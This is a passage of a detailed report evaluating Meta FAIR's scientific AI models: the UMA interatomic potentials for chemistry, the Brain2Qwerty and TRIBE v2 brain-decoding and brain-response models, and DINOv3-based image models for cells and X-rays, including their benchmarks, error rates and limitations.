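The catalyst result is the most impressive. Chemists want to know the adsorption energy, the change in energy when a molecule sticks to a surface. Earlier models predicted it in one step and had errors above 300 meV on this test. UMA instead predicts three total energies and subtracts:

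E_adsorption = E(surface with molecule) − E(surface) − E(molecule)

This cut the error by about 80%. In a more realistic test, where the model has to find the best place for a molecule to attach, UMA-M succeeded in 72% of cases, compared with 61% for the best earlier model.

UMA is weakest on metal-organic frameworks. Its error is lower than the previous best model's 316 meV, but still about three times the level at which predictions become useful. A company looking for a material to capture carbon dioxide would have to check UMA's candidates with DFT before making any of them.

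Levine and colleagues also tested the models on tasks that chemists perform. UMA-M compares the energies of different shapes of the same molecule with an average error of only 0.06 kcal/mol. The error is 0.55 kcal/mol for adding or removing a proton, but it rises to 3.15 for adding or removing an electron and 7.73 for the energy gap between two spin states. An error of 7.73 kcal/mol is large enough to make the wrong spin state appear to be the stable one, and in many metal catalysts the spin state affects which reactions occur. The newer UMA-S-1.2 reduces the spin error to 5.69 kcal/mol, which is still far above 1 kcal/mol.

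### Atoms that are far apart

Electric charges attract or repel each other over long distances, but UMA passes information only between atoms within 6 Å of each other. Information can travel further through a chain of atoms, but not across a gap wider than 6 Å. Wood and colleagues give the example of a molecule that starts 7 Å above a catalyst's surface. UMA models no interaction between the two.

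Levine and colleagues measured the effect by pulling clusters of molecules apart. The older small model, UMA-S-1.1, had an average error of 0.47 kcal/mol at short range and 4.49 kcal/mol once the gap exceeded 6 Å. UMA-S-1.2 reduced the long-range error to 0.74 kcal/mol. This is the clearest improvement in the 2026 update, and it makes older criticisms of UMA's long-range accuracy partly out of date.

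The harshest of those criticisms came from Princeton University in October 2025, in *Are Neural Scaling Laws Leading Quantum Chemistry Astray?* Lee and Dieng (2025) asked whether larger models trained on more data learn the underlying physics. They first trained their own models on stable molecules. As they added data, the models' errors on held-out molecules fell steadily, but the models got no better at predicting how the energy of a hydrogen molecule changes as its two atoms move apart.

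They then tested five large published models, including UMA-S-1.1 and UMA-M-1.1. Their training data does include breaking bonds, but the models still made serious errors on simple two-atom molecules. The most striking failure involved two bare protons. With no electrons, the energy follows directly from Coulomb's law and is proportional to 1/R, where R is the distance between the protons, but the models could not reproduce this curve.

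Chemists have little reason to simulate two bare protons, so this failure doesn't show that UMA's answers about ordinary molecules are wrong. The hydrogen test also has a weakness, because Lee and Dieng calculated their reference curves with a form of DFT that forces electrons to stay paired, while OMol25 uses a form that lets them separate when bonds break. The two forms disagree at long distances, which could explain part of the mismatch there but not the proton result. The proton result suggests that UMA learned patterns from its data without learning a basic rule behind them, so chemists should be wary of using it on structures unlike its training data.

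FAIR added pairs of atoms and single atoms to the training data for UMA-S-1.2, which may have fixed these cases. It is less clear that more data will solve the general problem. Larger models reduced the spin errors by only about a quarter, so Levine and colleagues concluded that larger models alone won't reduce them enough.

Other groups build the physics of long-range forces into their models. *Long-Range Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials for Defect Energetics in SrTiO3* (2026) compared four models on artificial arrangements of charged points. MACE, a widely used model with a distance cutoff, failed completely beyond that distance. MACE-LES, a version with an added electrostatic term, passed all four tests. The comparison did not include UMA, and real materials are more complicated than charged points. *A New Paradigm for Computational Chemistry* (2026) treats as an open question whether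 developers should write long-range forces into a model or let a flexible model learn them.

### Reactions and unfamiliar compounds

During a reaction, molecules pass through a short-lived arrangement called the transition state, at the top of the energy barrier between the starting materials and the products. Its energy largely determines how fast the reaction goes. Transition states are hard for a model because their bonds are half broken, and most datasets contain few such structures.

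*Reliable and Efficient Automated Transition-State Searches with Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Marks, Vandezande and Gomes, 2026) tested six fast methods, including both sizes of UMA, on 58 reactions. Each method traced a path from the starting molecules to the products and took the highest-energy point as its guess at the transition state, which DFT then refined and checked. The best method, a MACE model trained on OMol25, led to the right transition state 96.6% of the time. On organic reactions it needed fewer than four DFT force calculations per reaction, 94–96% fewer than with DFT throughout. UMA-M was slightly less reliable on small molecules but did better on larger ones and on reactions involving metals.

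This workflow is a sensible way to use such models in general, because DFT catches the model's mistakes. The result also shows that average error is a limited guide to a model's reliability. In Levine and colleagues' tests on neutral organic molecules, a MACE model trained on the same data had an average energy error of 1.54 kcal/mol, compared with 0.44 for UMA-M. A laboratory choosing on that number alone would have picked UMA-M, which was the less reliable of the two for finding transition states of small molecules.

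*FragmentFlow* (2026), which describes a method for generating transition states of large molecules, also reports that UMA's energies closely matched conventional calculations on reactions from the public dataset Transition1x. But OMol25 includes recalculated structures from Transition1x, so UMA had probably trained on very similar molecules.

The gaps in the training data matter more for less familiar chemistry. *Fine-Tuning a Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential for Oxygen Plasma Interactions with WS2* (2026) gives an example from electronics, where engineers might expose thin layers of tungsten disulfide to oxygen plasma. An oxygen molecule has two unpaired electrons, which affect how it breaks apart on a surface. The OC20 calculations ignore unpaired electrons, and OMat24 includes no gases reacting with surfaces, so none of UMA's settings quite fits. The remedy is to fine-tune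 UMA on new DFT calculations for the specific material, but the laboratory must then do some of the slow calculations itself.

UMA already has suitable training data for polymers, and its errors on them are small. *Radial Kernel Attention for Global Feature Exchange* (2026) tested UMA's two latest small versions on about 202,000 polymer structures. The better one, UMA-S-1.2.1, had an average error of 16 meV per structure, well within chemical accuracy. A specialised model with 20 million parameters still beat it by 28% on forces, but by less than 2% on total energy.

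### Rival models

UMA has many competitors, and several of them depend on Meta's data. The MACE model that did best on transition states was trained on Meta's OMol25 dataset, as was a version of Orb, a model from Orbital Materials. In the transition-state tests, Marks and colleagues found that models trained on OMol25 clearly outperformed the others. The dataset may prove more important than UMA, since anyone with a better model design can train on it.

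UMA-M narrowly led other models at identifying stable crystals when it was released. Matbench Discovery is a public benchmark for this task, with a perfect score of 1. Wood and colleagues report scores of 0.929 for UMA-M, 0.925 for FAIR's earlier eSEN and 0.905 for Orb v3, after fine-tuning UMA to match the benchmark's DFT settings. Developers regularly submit new models to the benchmark, so these rankings may no longer hold.

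With 1,000 atoms on one H100, Orb v3 runs 30 steps per second, while UMA-S-1.2 and a MACE model designed for materials each run 24. UMA's advantage is in memory. The small UMA models were the only ones in the comparison that could fit 50,000 atoms on a single processor.

Some tasks no longer distinguish the leading models. *Optimizing Cross-Domain Transfer for Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025), which introduced a rival called 7net-Omni, tested how well models predict the energy needed to twist drug-like molecules around a bond, and every model had an average error well below 1 kcal/mol. Other simple tasks remain hard. In *Benchmarking Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials on Elemental Systems* (2025), Tahmasbi, Knüpfer and colleagues tested three MACE models, Microsoft's MatterSim and a model called PET-MAD on pure elements. Most predicted the volumes of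 metals such as iron and copper accurately but did much worse on the groups of elements that include sodium and calcium.

Competitors vary in how open they are. The developers of AceFF-2, a model for small molecules, trained it on an internal dataset, although *AceFF* (2026) also describes a version trained on part of OMol25. The Japanese service Matlantis offers its PFP model only online, so customers cannot download the weights. FAIR has published the DFT settings behind UMA, so a scientist who doubts a prediction can run DFT on the same structure with the same settings.

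### What agreement with DFT leaves out

A model that matched DFT perfectly would also reproduce DFT's errors. The theory is exact in principle, but it depends on a functional whose exact form is unknown, so every practical calculation uses an approximation. PBE, the functional behind OMat24, tends to predict slightly oversized crystals. A model trained on OMat24 learns the same error, and reproducing it raises the model's benchmark score.

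ωB97M-V is more accurate for molecules, but it has trouble with the same kinds of structure that give UMA trouble. Standard DFT often describes stretched bonds poorly, because the electrons can no longer share one simple arrangement. Many metal complexes cause a similar problem. For these, UMA adds its own error to one that was already there, and comparing it with DFT reveals only UMA's share.

DFT also covers less than most chemists want to know. It gives the energy of atoms in fixed positions, whereas a drug binds to a protein in warm water, with everything moving. Levine and colleagues acknowledge this, and tested the energy between a drug-like molecule and a protein pocket as a stand-in for how tightly a drug binds, since measuring real binding strength would need long simulations as well.

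Laboratory measurements avoid these problems, and *UniFFBench* uses them as its standard instead of DFT. A stronger test is to predict a result before doing the experiment. FAIR came close to this in 2024, when it made and tested several hundred catalyst samples with the University of Toronto and the company VSParticle. The team combined the measurements with AI-assisted calculations on about 20,000 materials and identified platinum as a leading catalyst for producing hydrogen, although none of its samples contained platinum. Chemists already knew that platinum was excellent for this, so the result tested the method but was not a new discovery.

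That project came before UMA. None of the UMA results above comes from a compound that chemists made based on the model's predictions. To test UMA the same way, a laboratory would have to make some compounds the model ranks highly and some it ranks poorly, then check whether the measurements agree with the rankings.

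## Experiments on volunteers in neuroscience

Researchers can test FAIR's brain models more directly than its chemistry models because they can compare the brain models with recordings from people. Brain2Qwerty uses volunteers' brain activity to reconstruct sentences they type. TRIBE v2 predicts how the brain will respond to a film or podcast. According to Meta, Pierre Bourdillon's epilepsy project in Paris uses both models.

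### EEG, MEG and functional MRI

Active neurons produce tiny electric currents. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the resulting voltages with electrodes on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields with sensors around the head. Both are fast enough to follow brain activity during a single keystroke. The skull blurs the voltages much more than the magnetic fields, so MEG usually gives a clearer signal.

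Functional MRI (fMRI) detects the extra oxygen-rich blood that flows to active brain tissue and locates it to within a few millimetres. But this blood response peaks about five seconds after the event that caused it, and by then a person listening to speech has heard another dozen words.

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, a survey of the field, give typical examples of each method. The table adds rough costs.

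| Method | Example of speed | Precision in space | Cost and setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | 1,024 readings a second | Low | Tens of thousands of dollars; portable |
| MEG | 1,000 readings a second | Moderate | Millions of dollars; shielded room |
| fMRI | One image every 2 seconds | High (2.6 mm cubes) | Millions of dollars; hospital scanner |

### Decoding typed sentences

*Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first Brain2Qwerty experiment, with 35 healthy adults in Spain who could type accurately on a covered keyboard. Twenty typed during EEG and 20 during MEG, including five who did both. They typed for a little under an hour per session. Each Spanish sentence appeared on a screen one word at a time, and after a 1.5-second pause the volunteer typed it from memory.

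While the volunteers typed, the screen showed only a small square that turned slightly with each keystroke. This kept their eyes from moving along a line of text, since those movements could have given the decoder clues unrelated to typing. For MEG, the team replaced the keyboard's metal springs with silver ones, because ordinary springs disturb the magnetic sensors.

The decoder works in three stages:

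1. A convolutional network, which detects patterns in short stretches of signal, examines half a second of brain activity around each key press and estimates which of 29 keys or key groups the volunteer meant to press.
2. A transformer considers all the key presses in the sentence together and revises the estimates.
3. A small language model, trained on Spanish Wikipedia, favours sequences of letters that are common in Spanish.

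One volunteer typed LAS TEORIAS REDUCEN LOS NUMEROS ("the theories reduce the numbers"). The first stage produced LAS TANGPAS RE UDNNDL SLINDIIS. The transformer improved this to LAS GEOOLAS REDICEN LOS NUMEIOS, and the language model corrected the rest.

The main measure of success is the character error rate (CER). It counts the smallest number of single-character changes that would turn the decoded text into the correct text, and divides it by the length of the correct text:

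CER = (substitutions + deletions + additions) ÷ number of characters

The transformer's version of the sentence has three wrong letters in TEORIAS, one in REDUCEN and one in NUMEROS. The correct sentence has 31 characters, including spaces:

CER = (5 + 0 + 0) ÷ 31 ≈ 16%

The word error rate (WER) applies the same formula to whole words. Three of the five words are wrong, so the WER is 60%. A decoder can therefore get most letters right and still produce text that is hard to read.

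Lévy and colleagues reported an average character error rate of 32% with MEG and 67% with EEG. The MEG results ranged from 19% for the best volunteer to 45% for the worst. The later version in *Nature Neuroscience* has slightly lower averages of 29% and 65%, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. In Live Science's *New AI model converts your thought into full written speech*, the neuroscientist Alexander Huth called the work "a real step in decoding".

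The team tested the decoder on sentences left out of training, and grouped similar sentences so that near-copies could not end up in both the training and test sets. But the same people supplied the data for both sets, so the result doesn't show that the decoder works on someone new. The decoder also did poorly on words that were not in the training set, with a CER of 68% before the language model's corrections.

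### What version 2 changed

Version 1 required the exact time of each keypress, whereas Version 2 finds the characters in a continuous recording without it. Zhang, Levy and colleagues collected about ten times more data per person for this harder task (*Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, 2026). They recorded nine volunteers with MEG for ten hours each while the volunteers typed a total of 22,000 sentences.

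*Text Without Typing* describes the new decoder. An encoder turns the brain signal into characters. A second network groups the encoder's output into words and matches them to the numerical representations of words in Qwen3-4B, a Chinese open-weight language model. A version of Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on the volunteers' data then writes the sentence.

The Decoder gives the average errors with and without a language model:

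| Decoder | Character error rate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 28% | 55% |
| Encoder with a version 1-style language model | 26% | 43% |
| Full version 2 | 31% | 39% |

The large language model gets more words right but more letters wrong, because it writes fluent sentences even when the signal is too weak to support them. For the volunteer with the worst results, it wrote "had she not fallen down the stairs" when the sentence was "cars are not allowed on this road". Such an error could be worse for a patient than garbled text, since a nurse reading the screen would have no sign of the mistake.

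Meta's announcement, *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026), contrasts the 61% word accuracy of Brain2Qwerty version 2 with 8% for "other non-invasive methods". The 8% appears to come from an earlier fMRI study, mentioned by The Decoder, that had word error rates of 92–94%. It is fairer to compare the large language model with the older kind of language model on the same MEG data, and there it adds only four percentage points. *Myovox* (2026), which describes a similar decoder for facial muscles, reports that the Brain2Qwerty team concluded that the quality of the encoder matters most.

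Meta says that more than half of the best volunteer's sentences had at most one wrong word, while The Decoder puts the figure at 47%. Both report that the volunteer's average word accuracy was 78%.

*Text Without Typing* reports that training on all nine people together lowered the median word error rate by almost 19 percentage points compared with training on each person alone. The encoder's character error rate fell from roughly 50% with 20 hours of data to 25% with 90 hours, without levelling off. Meta suggests that more data alone could further narrow the gap with implants.

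That may be true, but the trend can't continue for long. The error falls by about the same number of points each time the data grows by the same factor, and 4.5 times as much data removed 25 points. If the pattern held, another 4.5-fold increase, to about 400 hours, would remove every error, which is implausible with such a noisy signal. Nobody knows how close accuracy will get to an implant's before the improvement slows.

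The team also asked three AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 to improve the decoder. The agents found several useful changes to its training when the task was narrow, but their code changes crashed most of the computing jobs when it was open-ended.

### Testing whether the text comes from the brain

A decoder can score well by using clues unrelated to brain activity. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) reports a serious example in another Meta system, which identifies words people hear or read. *Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants* (2024) introduced that system.

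The system takes a three-second clip of brain signal from the start of each word and processes all the clips from a sentence together. Most words last much less than three seconds, so neighbouring clips overlap. By matching the shared parts, the network can work out when the next word began and roughly how long each word lasted. Duration is a strong clue to which word was said, because "the" takes much less time to say than "hospital".

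Jayalath and Parker Jones, who work at Oxford, replaced the brain recordings with artificial signals that had the same overlaps. They measured accuracy on the 50 most common words, giving each word equal weight:

- The system scored 22.3% with real brain recordings and 22.0% with the artificial signals.
- When the researchers removed the overlaps from the artificial signals, the score fell to 5.8%.
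- A decoder that processed each real brain clip separately scored 9.5%.

Almost all the benefit of processing the words together therefore came from timing. Stéphane d'Ascoli, who led the Meta study, checked a draft of the Oxford paper. The paper's results also explain why processing the words together helped in all but two of Meta's nine datasets. Those two were the only ones in which every word appeared for the same length of time.

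Brain2Qwerty does much better on this test. Version 1 identified 34.9% of characters from real MEG signals and 6.8% from artificial ones, while guessing would give 3.45%. Version 2 doesn't use clips that start at known times, so it can't use the same shortcut.

The language model is a separate problem, but controls by Jayalath and Parker Jones showed that the one in their decoder of heard words could not produce the right sentences by itself. On a set of simple patient requests, the word error rate was 73.8% for a language model with no brain data and 74.3% for the brain decoder without a language model. Together they reached 36.6%, using five recordings of each word. The error rate rose to 97.1% when the researchers fed in random noise and to 88.3% when they matched real brain responses to the wrong words.

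In version 2 of Brain2Qwerty, the encoder gets 72% of characters right before the large language model adds anything. This is some evidence that the text comes from the brain signal, although a network trained on sentences can also learn some spelling habits. The sentence about the stairs shows that the final text may depend very little on the brain signal in a particular case.

### Typing, thought and paralysis

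Brain2Qwerty mostly decodes finger movements, although Live Science's headline says that it "converts your thought" into text. The researchers chose the sentences, and the volunteers physically typed them. When version 1 made mistakes, it tended to confuse keys that are close together. Its first stage also learned to separate left-hand from right-hand keys, although nobody had labelled the hands. Yang and colleagues point out that to show that a decoder conveys a person's own message, researchers would have to let users choose their messages and withhold them from the decoder.

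Patients who are completely paralysed might need the system most, but they cannot type the sentences needed to train it. Lévy and colleagues suggest asking patients to imagine typing, or building a decoder that works on people it was not trained on, but they have not yet shown either in patients.

The scanner is another obstacle. The brain's magnetic field is hundreds of millions of times weaker than the Earth's, so conventional MEG needs a shielded room. The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) concludes that the machine is suited to hospitals rather than homes. Newer sensors work at room temperature and fit into a helmet, but they still need shielding. The Decoder reports that version 2 worked almost as well with half the sensors, which could make such a helmet simpler.

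The system also does not yet produce text while the user types. Meta calls version 2 "capable of real-time sentence decoding", but The Decoder reports that it removes one barrier to real-time use without achieving it. The Next Web wrongly says that the current design needs the time of each key press, which only version 1 did.

Implants already do much better. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, published in March 2026, tested electrodes inside the brains of two people, one with a spinal cord injury and one with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. The participants tried to move their fingers as if typing, and a computer turned their brain signals into text at up to 22 words a minute. That is close to the average person's texting speed, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to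 type using their thoughts*.

The implant's word error rate was 1.6%, or about one wrong word in every six sentences of ten words each. At 39%, Brain2Qwerty v2 gets about four words wrong in each such sentence. The implant also needed as few as 30 sentences for calibration, while each MEG volunteer spent ten hours in the scanner.

The implant study is encouraging for MEG because it shows that the brain still produces usable typing signals after paralysis. It is not yet known whether sensors outside the head can detect those signals clearly enough. If they can, patients could avoid the risk of bleeding and infection from brain surgery and the difficulty of keeping an implant working for years. For now, someone who needs to communicate and can safely have surgery would get far more from an implant than from MEG.

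### Predicting brain activity with TRIBE v2

TRIBE v2 predicts what an fMRI scanner would record from a person watching a film or listening to a story. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, built it on three existing AI models: V-JEPA 2 for video, Wav2Vec-BERT for sound and Llama 3.2 for the transcript. It works as follows:

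1. Each of the three models turns its input into a list of numbers, twice for every second of the film.
2. A transformer combines the lists across 100 seconds, so that earlier scenes can affect the prediction.
3. A final layer predicts the activity at 20,484 points on the brain's surface, once a second. It has separate settings for each person in the training data and one set for people it has never seen.

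The training data consists of 452 hours of fMRI that other research groups had collected from 25 people. The volunteers watched films, short clips and the television series *Friends*, or listened to podcasts. Four of them supplied about 60% of the hours.

To score TRIBE v2, the researchers compare its predictions with real recordings using the Pearson correlation, R. If pₜ is the predicted activity at time t, mₜ is the measured activity, and p̄ and m̄ are their averages, then:

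R = Σₜ(pₜ − p̄)(mₜ − m̄) ÷ √[Σₜ(pₜ − p̄)² × Σₜ(mₜ − m̄)²]

An R of 1 means that the predicted and measured responses rise and fall in perfect proportion, and an R of 0 means that they have no linear relationship. R ignores the size of the response, so a prediction can score 1 even if every rise and fall is half as large as it should be.

The researchers tested TRIBE v2 on 695 people who were not in the training data. In the dataset with the clearest recordings, the correlation (R) between the model's predictions and the group's average response was close to 0.4. This was about twice the correlation between a typical volunteer's own scan and the group average. The model can score higher because it predicts what people have in common, while one person's scan contains a lot of noise and personal variation. An R of 0.4 accounts for only about 16% of the variation in the signal.

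The team improved the model's predictions for individuals by fine-tuning it on up to an hour of each person's data. The predictions were then two to four times as accurate as those of a simpler model trained only on that person's data. *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) introduced an earlier version, which won an international contest for predicting brain responses to films that were not in the training data.

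The most ambitious use of TRIBE v2 is to run experiments on the model instead of on people. The researchers gave it pictures of faces, places, bodies and written words, as in classic brain-imaging studies, and it predicted activity in the areas that neuroscientists associate with each category. It also reproduced several findings about language, including a stronger response on the left side of the brain to sentences than to lists of words.

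These results make the model useful for planning a study, such as choosing which film clips are worth expensive scanner time. Like FAIR's platinum result, they are weaker evidence that the model can make discoveries, because scientists already knew the answers.

The model also has a known weakness in vision. To save memory, the researchers averaged the video information across the whole picture, which discards where things appear. Real brains keep this information. For example, an object on the left activates the visual cortex on the right. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) points out that the original tests did not cover this kind of map or the brain's map of sound pitch. It predicts from the averaging alone that TRIBE v2 will not show the left–right pattern.

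*RABBiT* (2026) reports that its competing model predicted activity in visual areas better than TRIBE v2 did when people listened to stories and both models received only sound. TRIBE v2 can run without video, but it works best with all three inputs, so the result is weak evidence of how the two models would compare on films.

D'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that the model covers only people who are watching or listening, and leaves out touch, smell and action. It also doesn't account for disease. A doctor therefore can't assume its predictions apply to a patient with epilepsy, whose brain may differ from the average in relevant ways.

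Much of the work in such projects is preparing the data. TRIBE v2's eight datasets came in different formats, and the team had to map them all onto the same standard brain before training. Meta's NeuralSet software processes brain data on this scale, and a companion tool, NeuralBench, provides standard tests for comparing models. One test, Meta's *Typing decoding*, uses the Brain2Qwerty v1 recordings and keeps some sentences back for testing.

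### The privacy of brain data

The Basque research centre that ran the first typing experiment has published the recordings, so other scientists can check Meta's results. The volunteers gave informed consent, and the centre removed their anatomical brain scans, eye-tracking data and videos from the published data.

This makes it harder to identify anyone, but the recordings still differ from person to person, which is why version 1 of Brain2Qwerty has a separate layer for each volunteer. Someone with another recording of the same person might be able to match the two. The centre can't recall copies already downloaded, and future software may extract information that the volunteers did not expect to reveal. The licence forbids commercial use but can't prevent misuse.

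A more common fear is that someone could read a person's mind in secret. Today's typing decoders could hardly be used this way, because the user has to sit in a scanner and cooperate for hours. A decoder that worked on new people without training would help patients who cannot type, but it would also weaken this protection by removing the need for hours of cooperation.

Other research comes closer to reading private thoughts. Scientific American's *AI Decodes Visual Brain Activity* describes an fMRI method that writes captions for what people see or imagine. Yang and colleagues discuss implant recordings from four people in which inner speech produced brain activity similar to that of attempted speech. An implant could therefore pick up words that its user never meant to share. In the same recordings, a separate signal linked to the intention to move helped to distinguish inner speech from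 attempted speech, and this might serve as a safeguard. Jayalath and Parker Jones argue that practical systems should decode only signals that users provide deliberately and with informed consent.

Meta's involvement raises a further concern, since the company makes most of its money from targeted advertising. Jean-Rémi King, who leads its brain research, has said that the work is "not at all towards products" because the technology is too difficult, according to Gadget Review's *Meta's New AI System Translates Brain Activity to Text with 80% Accuracy*. His statement describes the team's current aims and doesn't bind Meta if the technology becomes practical. Meta has also set up a $5 million fund to encourage other groups to publish brain recordings.

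## Image models measured on cells, scans and X-ray data

Microscopes and X-ray machines produce images much faster than experts can label them. Meta has two models that reduce the labelling needed. DINOv3 learns to describe images from unlabelled examples, and Segment Anything Model 3 (SAM 3) finds and outlines the objects a user asks for. Meta developed both model families mainly on everyday images. In published tests on cells and medical scans, models from both families did far better after further training on scientific images.

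### How DINOv3 learns without labels

In *self-supervised learning*, a network trains on a task that a computer can create from raw data, so nobody has to label anything. DINOv3's task is to describe different parts of the same picture in the same way. The training uses two versions of one network, a teacher and a student. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, repeat these steps for each image:

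1. The computer cuts out two large crops and eight small ones.
2. The teacher processes the large crops, and the student processes all ten.
3. Each network turns a crop into a list of numbers, its *features*, and uses them to assign probabilities to a large set of unnamed categories.
4. The computer adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
5. It then moves the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's.

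If tₖ and sₖ are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to category k, the loss for a pair of crops is:

L = −Σₖ tₖ log sₖ

Suppose a photograph shows a dog and one small crop contains only an ear. To match the teacher's output for the whole dog, the student has to learn that this kind of ear belongs to a dog. The networks' outputs would also match if they were the same for every image, so training includes extra terms that keep the outputs spread out.

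The student also has to predict the teacher's features for patches, small squares of the image that are hidden from it. Patch features matter for outlining objects. After about 200,000 training steps, DINOv3 kept getting better at naming what was in a picture but got worse at marking where it was, because the features of unrelated patches had become too similar.

Siméoni and colleagues solved this with *Gram anchoring*, which compares the student with an earlier version of the teacher whose patch features were still good. If each row of the matrix X holds the features of one patch, XXᵀ lists how similar every patch is to every other. The extra loss is the squared difference between the student's list and the earlier teacher's:

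L_Gram = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

The features can still change, as long as the pattern of similarities stays about the same. Outlining improved within 10,000 steps.

Most of the training images came from public Instagram posts. Meta started with about 17 billion images and used software to select a varied set of 1.689 billion. The full model has 6.7 billion parameters, but most laboratories would use one of the smaller versions that Meta trained to imitate it. A popular one has about 300 million parameters.

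A laboratory can leave these weights unchanged ("frozen") and train only a small classifier on the features. In one set of tests described below, the classifier had 2.7 million parameters, less than 1% of the total. Training only the classifier takes far fewer labelled examples than training the whole network, which suits a field with millions of images but few experts to label them.

### Cell-DINO and DINO-BoC

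Wolfgang Pernice's group at Columbia University and FAIR adapted DINO to fluorescence microscopy, in which dyes make parts of a cell glow. Conventional software measures features that a researcher chose in advance, such as the size of the nucleus, so it can miss unexpected changes in a study of a rare disease.

In *Cell-DINO* (2025), Moutakanni, Couprie and colleagues trained DINOv2, the previous version of the method, on cell images. Their main test used the Human Protein Atlas, a public collection in which experts have labelled where a particular protein appears in the cell. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels and has a maximum of 100.

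On images of single cells, Cell-DINO scored 78.5. SimCLR and MAE, two other self-supervised methods trained on the same images, scored 65.2 and 58.2. Cell-DINO's lead over SimCLR was much smaller on images of many cells, at 65.5 to 62.9. Cell-DINO's advantage over a network trained only on labelled images was largest when labels were scarce. With 1% of the single-cell labels, it scored 70% higher.

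That network was fairly basic, so two public competitions provide a harder test. Hundreds of teams had tuned models specifically to locate proteins in these images. Cell-DINO with a small classifier would have placed in the top 9% of entries in one competition and the top 12% in the other.

The team also tested whether Cell-DINO could help identify how a drug works, using images of lung cancer cells treated with 1,571 approved drugs. Cell-DINO scored 7.67 out of 100 on a measure of how well it ranked the possible mechanisms, compared with 7.65 for SubCell, a rival trained on Human Protein Atlas images. The difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and both scores are low. Cell-DINO's features might help a researcher choose which drugs to study next, but they can't establish how a drug works.

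Cell-DINO takes a fixed number of channels, the separate layers of an image that each show one dye, so a model trained on four channels doesn't suit a laboratory that uses five. DINO-BoC, short for "bag of channels", processes each channel separately and then combines the features, so it accepts any number. In *Scaling Channel-Adaptive Self-Supervised Learning*, De Lorenci, Yi and colleagues (2025) found that separate processing did substantially better than joint processing when they trained on large datasets, even though a model that processes all the channels together can learn how they relate, such as whether a protein overlaps with the nucleus.

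The supplement to *Cell-DINO* recommends that laboratories try the ready-made Cell-DINO models first and switch to DINO-BoC if the channels don't match. *CHAMMI-75* (2026), by other researchers, addresses the same problem with a public collection of images from 75 biological studies for training models that accept any set of channels.

### False signals from batches of cells

Suppose a laboratory photographs cells from patients on Monday and cells from healthy people on Tuesday, and the dye is slightly brighter on Monday. A model could separate the two groups perfectly by brightness and appear to have found a sign of the disease. Biologists call such differences *batch effects*. They can come from the dye, the microscope, the plate that holds the cells or a cell's position on the plate.

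Self-supervised models are especially prone to this problem because they train without labels showing which differences matter. *Metadata-guided Consistency Learning for High Content Images* (2022) found that an early version of DINO grouped cells by the batch they came from rather than by their biology. *Weakly Supervised Set-Consistency Learning Improves Morphological Profiling of Single-Cell Images* (2024) warned that DINO's features might reflect things like cell position even when the usual measures of batch effects looked good.

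Cell-DINO has the same weakness. Moutakanni and colleagues repeated their drug test without a standard correction that reduces differences between batches:

| Model | Score with correction | Score without | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell-DINO | 7.67 | 5.48 | −28% |
| SubCell | 7.65 | 6.18 | −19% |
| OpenPhenom | 6.40 | 4.09 | −36% |

Without the correction, SubCell clearly beats Cell-DINO. Batch effects lowered the scores in this test by hiding the biology, but they can also raise scores, as in the Monday and Tuesday example. Moutakanni and colleagues found no evidence that Cell-DINO is less prone to batch effects than other methods.

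Meta wrote in its November release that the adapted DINO models "generate unbiased representations of the inner workings of cells". The representations are unbiased only in the sense that nobody chose in advance what to measure.

Batch effects are a particular danger in rare-disease research because there are few patients, and their samples may come from different hospitals at different times. The published tests of Cell-DINO used standard laboratory cell lines, not cells from people with rare diseases. A convincing test would put patients' cells and healthy cells on the same plates, then check whether the model could still tell them apart in samples another laboratory prepared.

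### Using records in place of expert labels

FINO, the newest of the three Columbia models, is meant to make better use of the records, or *metadata*, that laboratories already keep about their images. In *Who Needs Labels?*, Gardès, Yi and colleagues (2026) continue DINOv3's self-supervised training on scientific images while using selected metadata to guide the features it learns.

In the Human Protein Atlas, the useful record is the antibody, the molecule that carries the dye to a particular protein. FINO keeps an average set of features, pₘ, for each antibody m. If f is the set of features for a new image, the extra loss is:

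L = −log [exp(f·pₘ/τ) ÷ Σₙ exp(f·pₙ/τ)]

The constant τ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences. The loss is low when the image is closer to the average for its own antibody than to the averages for other antibodies. When researchers want the model to ignore a record, such as the time of day in wildlife photographs, FINO reverses the training signal so that the features carry less information about it.

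Gardès and colleagues compared FINO with simpler ways of using DINOv3, keeping the network size the same. The table shows F1 scores for locating proteins in cells and AUROC for chest X-rays. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks an X-ray with a given finding above one without it, so guessing would score 50.

| Method | Cells (F1) | Chest X-rays (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| New network trained with labels | 44.7 | 76.8 |
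| DINOv3, frozen | 42.2 | 75.9 |
| DINOv3, fine-tuned with labels | 52.6 | 80.7 |
| DINOv3, more self-supervised training | 60.0 | 81.1 |
| FINO | 61.2 | 81.7 |
| Published specialised system | 59.4 | 81.7 |

Frozen DINOv3 did slightly worse on both tasks than a network that had never been trained on photographs. The features it learned from Instagram images therefore work poorly on cells and X-rays without further training, though they are a good starting point for it.

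The additional self-supervised training raised the score on cells by almost 18 points, and the metadata added about one more. In tests at lower resolution, the metadata added 1.7 points, while repeated runs of FINO typically varied by 0.7. The antibody is also a strong clue to the protein's location, because images with the same antibody show the same protein, which is often in the same part of the cell.

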